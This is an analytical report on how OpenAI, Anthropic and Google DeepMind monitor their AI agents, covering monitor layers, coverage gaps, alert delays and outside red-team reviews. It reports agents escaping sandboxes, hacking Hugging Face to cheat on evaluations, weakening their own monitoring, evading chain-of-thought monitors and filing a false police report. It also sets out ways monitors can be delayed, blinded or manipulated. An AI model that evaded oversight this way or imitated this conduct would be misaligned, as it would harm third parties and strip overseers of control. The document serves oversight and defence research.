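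Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms, as NDTV Profit (2026) explains. The system also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because OpenAI is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes flag a share e of the traffic, the next layer therefore reads a share

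e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

With e at 10%, this comes to 14.5%.

The reinforcement learning runs of frontier models and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean they flag too much of this traffic for screening to save much. If they flagged 90%, Layer 1 would still have to read 90.5%. Skipping the probes also means that their blind spots don't affect the monitoring of these workloads.

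Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Diario TI (2026) reports that this monitor gets the same context the agent had when it acted. For the two workloads that skip the probes, the monitor runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window (the text a model can take in at once). OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, in which time an agent that takes a step every 20 seconds would take 90 steps.

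If Layer 1 flags something, a Layer 2 agent investigates. It can read the monitored agent's full history across several context windows, find out what an evaluation was for, and run code in a sandbox to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, and its reports go to reviewers who look for patterns across cases.

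Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads. It compares the session record with network logs, other system data and information about past incidents, and the security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. The agent didn't write this extra evidence, so it should add more than having another model read the same text. For example, a network log shows a connection to an outside server whatever excuse the agent gave. But Layer 3 receives only the cases that the earlier layers pass on, so a good excuse that gets past Layer 1 is never compared with the log.

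### When people hear about an alert

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging, the system that calls a person on duty, is switched on. For much of the traffic, paging isn't always on because there are too many false alarms.

| Workload | First layer | Layer 3 | Paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Layer 1 | Yes | At any hour |
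| Internal Codex traffic | Layer 1 | Yes | Switched off |
| Evaluations | Probes | Yes | Working hours |
| Other monitored traffic | Probes | Only if sensitive | Working hours |

Internal Codex traffic gets the most thorough automated review, but its alerts do not page anyone, so an alert raised at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The false alarm rate limits the whole system, however good the investigators are. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. With that safeguard, false alarms would waste computing time, which a developer might find more acceptable than waking staff every night.

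OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains that the company relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. This fits with the use of alerts that can page someone at night during frontier training.

### Coverage and the choice of reviewer

In March OpenAI said that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups. That figure left out the evaluations in which the July incident began. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later found that monitors may not have read about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for them between May and July. The October system covers more kinds of work. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it includes every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools. It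 also covers most workloads of the models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal deployments that use tools.

It is less clear which model does the reviewing. OpenAI compared monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6 and found that Sol caught significantly more than Terra or Luna, but acknowledged that part of Sol's lead came from a prompt optimised for Sol. Ben-Levi and colleagues found with their sceptical descriptions that a prompt that suits a strong monitor can fail to help a weak one, so OpenAI's comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of Sol's extra ability. The optimised prompt also suggests that OpenAI uses Sol as its reviewer. If so, the reviewer is now a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, the model it monitors, whereas in March it was OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

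OpenAI hasn't published the catch rates behind this comparison. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial sessions, audits current traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. Recorded incidents are the easiest of these tests, since a developer can adjust a monitor after each incident until the monitor would have caught it. A replay of the Hugging Face break-in raised an alert after about 30 minutes, but OpenAI had already studied that incident at length.

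### Monitoring training without teaching evasion

When a training sample sets off a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, because training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide its intent. The monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for an investigation to finish.

The flags still have some influence on training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks them during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change course. A developer that abandons whatever draws the most flags also favours models whose misconduct its monitors miss. A handful of such decisions puts some pressure on a model, though much less than a penalty on every sample would.

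Even without that pressure, the reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. For now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. As the reasoning reveals less, the system will depend more on probes, actions and records like the network logs.

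OpenAI runs a reduced version of the system when outside customers use tools with its models that are most capable of cyberattacks. This version can pause a conversation or alert a business customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers OpenAI's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has promised a customer not to keep any data. The classifiers that stop people from misusing chatbots are a separate system.

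### Anthropic's weaker monitors

Anthropic chose monitors that are weaker than the agents they watch. According to Diario TI (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an automated system that reads records of internal use after the fact. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The company says it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

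Anthropic's report came out on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors can see it, but gives no percentages. It reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations took place in this kind of traffic. An agent would have to misbehave in about 346 sessions before the sample was more likely than not to include one of them. If the monitor caught 80% of the harmful sessions it read, the agent would have to misbehave in about 433 sessions before it was more likely than not to be caught. OpenAI's 5% sample, which only supplements its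 probes, would more likely than not include a harmful session after 14. A 0.2% sample is still enough to measure common misconduct, but it would almost certainly miss a single break-in.

Besides the retrospective reader, Anthropic's February risk report lists monitoring of pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a shared program. By April, Anthropic was listing AI-assisted reviews of pull requests, as well as classifiers that can block actions in internal use. Reviewing code before it is merged can catch sabotage such as a backdoor in time, because a backdoor does no harm until the code is in use. But it can't stop an agent from sending data to an outside server while it works.

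Anthropic changed the system after the period that the August report covers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's retrospective monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them, which it modified so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Some environments stayed paused until people could check them by hand. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Coverage depends on how people start an agent as well as on the monitor.

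### Google DeepMind's prototype

On June 18, 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its AI agents. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) counts about 15 kinds of safeguard in the plan, including monitoring. Under the plan, DeepMind treats its agents much as a company treats employees who might turn against it. An internal prototype had already reviewed about a million completed coding tasks and escalated suspicious findings to people. DeepMind used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, to allow an immediate response to problems such as accidentally deleted data.

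DeepMind proposes to judge monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. A worked example shows why it needs all of them. If monitors read 90% of harmful sessions, flag 80% of those and people respond in time to half of the flags, the system stops

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 36%

of the harm. Raising the catch rate from 80% to a perfect 100% would bring this to 45%, while responding in time to every flag would bring it to 72%. The multiplication assumes that an agent doesn't pick its moment. One that knew which sessions went unread would choose those, and the system would stop nothing.

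The plan also raises the levels of monitoring and response as agents become better at evading detection and carrying out attacks. A diagram in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees with office* shows four levels of monitoring and three of response. The methods include monitoring agents' reasoning, actions and activations, and the responses range from later alerts to shutting an agent down. John Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security, told Fortune that parts of the plan were already in use, but the company doesn't specify which, according to Diario TI.

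DeepMind reports that most flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood instructions or tried too hard to please the user, with no adversarial intent. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own alerts in March. This is probably true of most misconduct, but flagged events are a biased sample because an overeager agent has little reason to hide. Suppose there were 900 overeager cases and 100 adversarial ones, and a monitor caught 90% of the overeager cases and 10% of the adversarial ones. Only 10 of the 820 flagged cases, or about 1%, would be adversarial, compared with 10% of all cases.

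### Comparing the companies

Every entry in this table comes from the companies' own accounts, except the last row, which lists published outside tests, and the entries that name METR.

| | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | Anthropic, August | Google DeepMind, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's strength relative to the agent | About equal | Apparently a generation behind the strongest agents | Weaker | Not reported |
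| What it reads | Full conversation, reasoning, tool calls and outputs | Activations, reasoning and tool use, then full history and network logs | Records of internal use, including reasoning | Records of coding tasks. The plan adds reasoning and activations |
| Delay | Up to 30 minutes after the session | Urgent alerts typically reach people in 15 minutes if paging is on | After the session. METR found human review days behind | Later review in the prototype, live for Gemini Spark |
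| Coverage | Over 99.9% of internal coding traffic | All training runs, evaluations and tool use for the strongest models | Most high-risk internal use, some of it sampled at 0.2% | About a million coding tasks, and Gemini Spark |
| Who acts on alerts | Safety and security staff | Security and training teams, with some automatic pauses | Human reviewers | Human reviewers for the prototype |
| Published outside test | METR and Redwood Research, on the version in use until July 21 | None of the expanded version | METR, on part of the system in March | None that Diario TI could find |

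How much these delays matter depends on the kind of harm. A fifteen-minute delay is too long to stop an agent from uploading a password, but a review several days later may be soon enough for a backdoor that hasn't been used yet.

OpenAI's choice of a strong reviewer makes most sense if overeager agents are the main danger. Such an agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a monitor with the same faults wouldn't be trying to protect it, so the developer loses little by using a monitor it trusts less. The monitor needs to be able to follow complicated work. But a reviewer trained in the same way as the agent may be just as likely to mistake a clever way around a restriction for good work, and making the reviewer more capable wouldn't necessarily fix this shared error.

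The case for a strong reviewer is weaker if agents might be scheming, and most of the evidence that they aren't scheming comes from the reviewer itself. A critic quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about DeepMind's plan, warning that it fails if a monitor protects its peer.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's weaker monitors, provided they are unable to scheme. Weaker models are also cheaper, so Anthropic may have chosen them for cost as well as trust. METR found that very basic manipulation could fool the monitors.

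OpenAI's practice in March of running older models alongside the newest one comes closest to the pairing of trusted and untrusted monitors discussed earlier. It is a real check only if a flag from an older model alone is enough to trigger human review.

Outsiders can check few of these claims. In both of METR's reviews, the company could remove what it considered confidential before publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured by how much bad news Anthropic had volunteered in its August report, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. Even a completely candid company can report only the misconduct it has found, and Anthropic was unlikely to find any in its 0.2% sample, as was OpenAI in the evaluations it didn't monitor.

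## What incidents and outside reviews show

Incidents sometimes reveal what a company's monitors missed, and outside reviewers can look for weaknesses before an agent uses them. The cases and reviews published in 2026 involve four kinds of failure:

- **Not monitored:** no monitor read the activity.
- **Not recognised:** a monitor read it but didn't see that it was harmful.
- **Late alarm:** the alarm came too late to prevent the harm.
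- **No action:** people had a warning in time and let the agent continue.

Training a monitor or combining it with others mainly helps it recognise harm. The other failures need different remedies, such as switching monitors on in more places, running them more often, or deciding who may stop an agent. One incident can involve several failures, and an early one can hide later ones. For example, if no monitor read a session, the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would have recognised the harm or whether anyone would have responded to its alarm.

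### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but they could download software through an internal package service. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

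Most of these agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't run on these evaluations. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider how it might help. Even a fairly weak monitor might have flagged that, so the capability gap probably had little to do with this failure.

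OpenAI also had several warnings that didn't depend on those monitors. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The warning didn't lead to a wider response | No action |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and let it continue | No action |
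| July 5 | Another alert followed an outage of the package service | Staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 | Message board's importance not recognised |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | The misalignment monitors weren't running | Not monitored |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluations | Late alarm |

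The clearest failure to act was on June 27. The staff who responded worked out that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but they may have thought this was normal for a hacking test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage didn't understand how much the agents were communicating, so the earlier findings evidently hadn't reached them in a useful form.

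The alarm on July 19 came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, and after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it on July 16. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents was about OpenAI's own systems, which the agents attacked after breaking into Hugging Face.

### A replay and a live detection

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded, four-layer monitoring system running. Diario TI reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the agents' activity contained enough evidence for an early alarm. The replay is much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI built the system, knew what had happened and ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

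The monitors may also have had an unfair advantage in the October replay. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used those improvements, it tested the monitor on a case that its developers had already used to improve it.

The 30-minute figure depends on which event OpenAI counted from. Agents reached the public internet on July 8, but a lead of just over 30 hours fits better with an escape on the night of July 9, when one agent broke out of its virtual machine and got past the network controls. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the alert came about a day or more after agents first had internet access.

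Replaying one incident also provides little evidence about false alarms. A monitor that flagged every agent in every hacking test would raise an alert just as quickly, but staff would soon ignore it. To measure false alarms, OpenAI would have to run the same monitor at the same threshold on evaluations in which agents attacked only permitted targets.

A recording also cannot show what people would have done with the alert. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. But its October system pages staff about evaluations only during working hours. Under that system, an alert on the night of Thursday, July 9, would have led to a page on Friday morning, still well before Saturday's breach. If everything had happened a day later, the breach would have begun on Sunday and staff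 would not have been paged until Monday. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes, which could prevent a breach during such a delay.

The September case is better evidence because the monitoring was live. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert while the run was still under way.

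Even so, the model had already reached the internet when the alarm came. The incident also happened during frontier training, the only work for which OpenAI pages staff at any hour. A similar escape during an evaluation on a Saturday could have gone unreviewed for much longer.

### Misread, late and found by outsiders

An incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows that a monitor can miss harmful activity in the material it reviews. According to Diario TI, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the agent's chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning apparently led the monitor to treat the actions as justified. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents' reasoning would have helped to expose them. A developer could guard against both possibilities by running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and escalating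 any case that either one flags, though this would also raise more false alarms.

In another case, a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic found out 72 days later, on September 28, too late to respond usefully. The remedy depends on whether a monitor had read the session and missed the problem or nobody had looked at it until September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which should prevent such actions even when monitoring fails.

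Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice unauthorized activity by AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* (2026) describes agents that wrote to a public wiki without permission and were not caught by any automated system. A moderator restored the front page nine times and spent five weeks cleaning up after the activity stopped on June 22. Four researchers later found the episode by working out where an agent with restricted internet access might try to leave messages. It is hard to tell from the outside whether OpenAI's monitors checked those sessions and misclassified them or never checked them.

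### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI at the end of July, but returned twice in August to ask questions, run more experiments and examine a fuller set of transcripts (METR, 2026). Their analysis is 91 pages long.

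OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the alarm on July 19. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff overlooked and how late the alarm came therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

The other was a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and that both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They examined the system as it was on and before July 21, so their findings don't describe the expanded version.

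Coverage was the main weakness METR could quantify. It estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Separately, monitors may have missed roughly 10% of the Codex traffic they were supposed to read. If the same 10% gap affected all eligible traffic, monitors would have read about 68% to 85% of the total.

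In March, OpenAI had put the gap in its monitoring at less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic. The figures differ so much partly because they cover different periods and kinds of work. A company that counts only the tools it has connected to its monitors can report nearly complete coverage even if agents running in other tools are not monitored.

The reviewers also found that an agent could in principle delay review indefinitely, or keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored. Even a monitor with a perfect catch rate would not protect against either. The published findings don't establish that any agent exploited these weaknesses.

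OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version is a broad summary, and OpenAI was allowed to remove sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed. The summary first stated that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected this on October 29 because one fix was still under way. Neither METR nor Redwood has verified the fixes.

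### METR at Anthropic

METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's internal monitoring and security. He found several new vulnerabilities and suspected that another 5 to 20 basic ones remained. One bug let some agent activity escape monitoring, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of Rein finding it. METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

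A stronger monitor helped against some attacks. Rein judged that an AI researcher with no security background could very easily get past the best monitors from six months earlier by disguising harmful actions. He estimated that his own attempts against Opus 4.6 would succeed about 20% of the time. But simple ways of manipulating a monitor still worked reliably, even when its instructions included warnings about them.

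Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, though the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. An agent that needs only one attempt may therefore well go undetected, even though one that makes many is likely to be caught eventually. Rein worried that an uncaught attack might enable a larger one, for instance by setting up an agent outside the company's control.

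The agents of the time were poor at planning such attacks. Rein gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked them to sort the good from the bad. The best model classified about 19 of the 32 correctly (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A researcher who works on monitoring got roughly 90% right on 12 of the questions. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the system depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. Training future agents on the relevant code could remove that protection even if the monitors stayed the same.

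On October 20, METR followed up with a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. It found areas with reduced coverage, simple ways to switch monitoring off, and human review that ran days behind.

### Detection without coverage

The reviews show that a better monitor would help little in some places. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions it reads, and harmful sessions are equally common in the traffic it reads and the traffic it doesn't.

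| Share of sessions read | Overall catch rate | Overall catch rate with a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 75% | 94% |
| 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The top two rows use the two ends of METR and Redwood's estimate for OpenAI. The third uses Anthropic's sampling rate for the traffic where its cybersecurity incidents took place. At that rate, replacing the monitor with a perfect one would catch four more harmful sessions in every 10,000. In July, OpenAI left monitors switched off, a problem that training them could not have fixed.

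The assumption that harm is spread evenly is probably too optimistic. In the evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor, it had also removed other safeguards and asked agents to practise hacking. Agents can also create gaps in monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened monitoring.

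Some ways of strengthening a monitor can still improve coverage indirectly. With a cheap first stage, a cascade may let a developer afford to read everything instead of a small sample. An ensemble, or a single monitor as capable as the agent, costs more per session and could reduce coverage if the budget is fixed. A developer with both a weak monitor and incomplete coverage should therefore compare the value of a better monitor with that of running the present one in more places.

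### Why disclosed cases don't give a miss rate

Suppose agents seriously misbehave ten times at one company and 200 times at another, and monitors catch nine cases at each. If both companies disclose everything they know, each would list nine incidents, though the first missed 10% of the misconduct and the second missed 95.5%.

The September detection can't show which company OpenAI resembles. A system that caught only 5% of serious misconduct would still have a 5% chance of catching a case drawn at random. This case also wasn't drawn at random, because OpenAI might never have learned of it if the monitors had missed it.

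The known failures are also a selected sample. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator noticed the agents because the agents caused trouble on other people's systems. An agent that quietly weakened a safety test, or put a backdoor in its own company's code, would leave no outside victim to complain. These cases show that each of the four failures can happen, but not how often.

Random audits can estimate how much a monitor misses, provided the sample comes from everything agents do. If the company samples only sessions its monitors already receive, it will never select an evaluation that ran with monitoring switched off.
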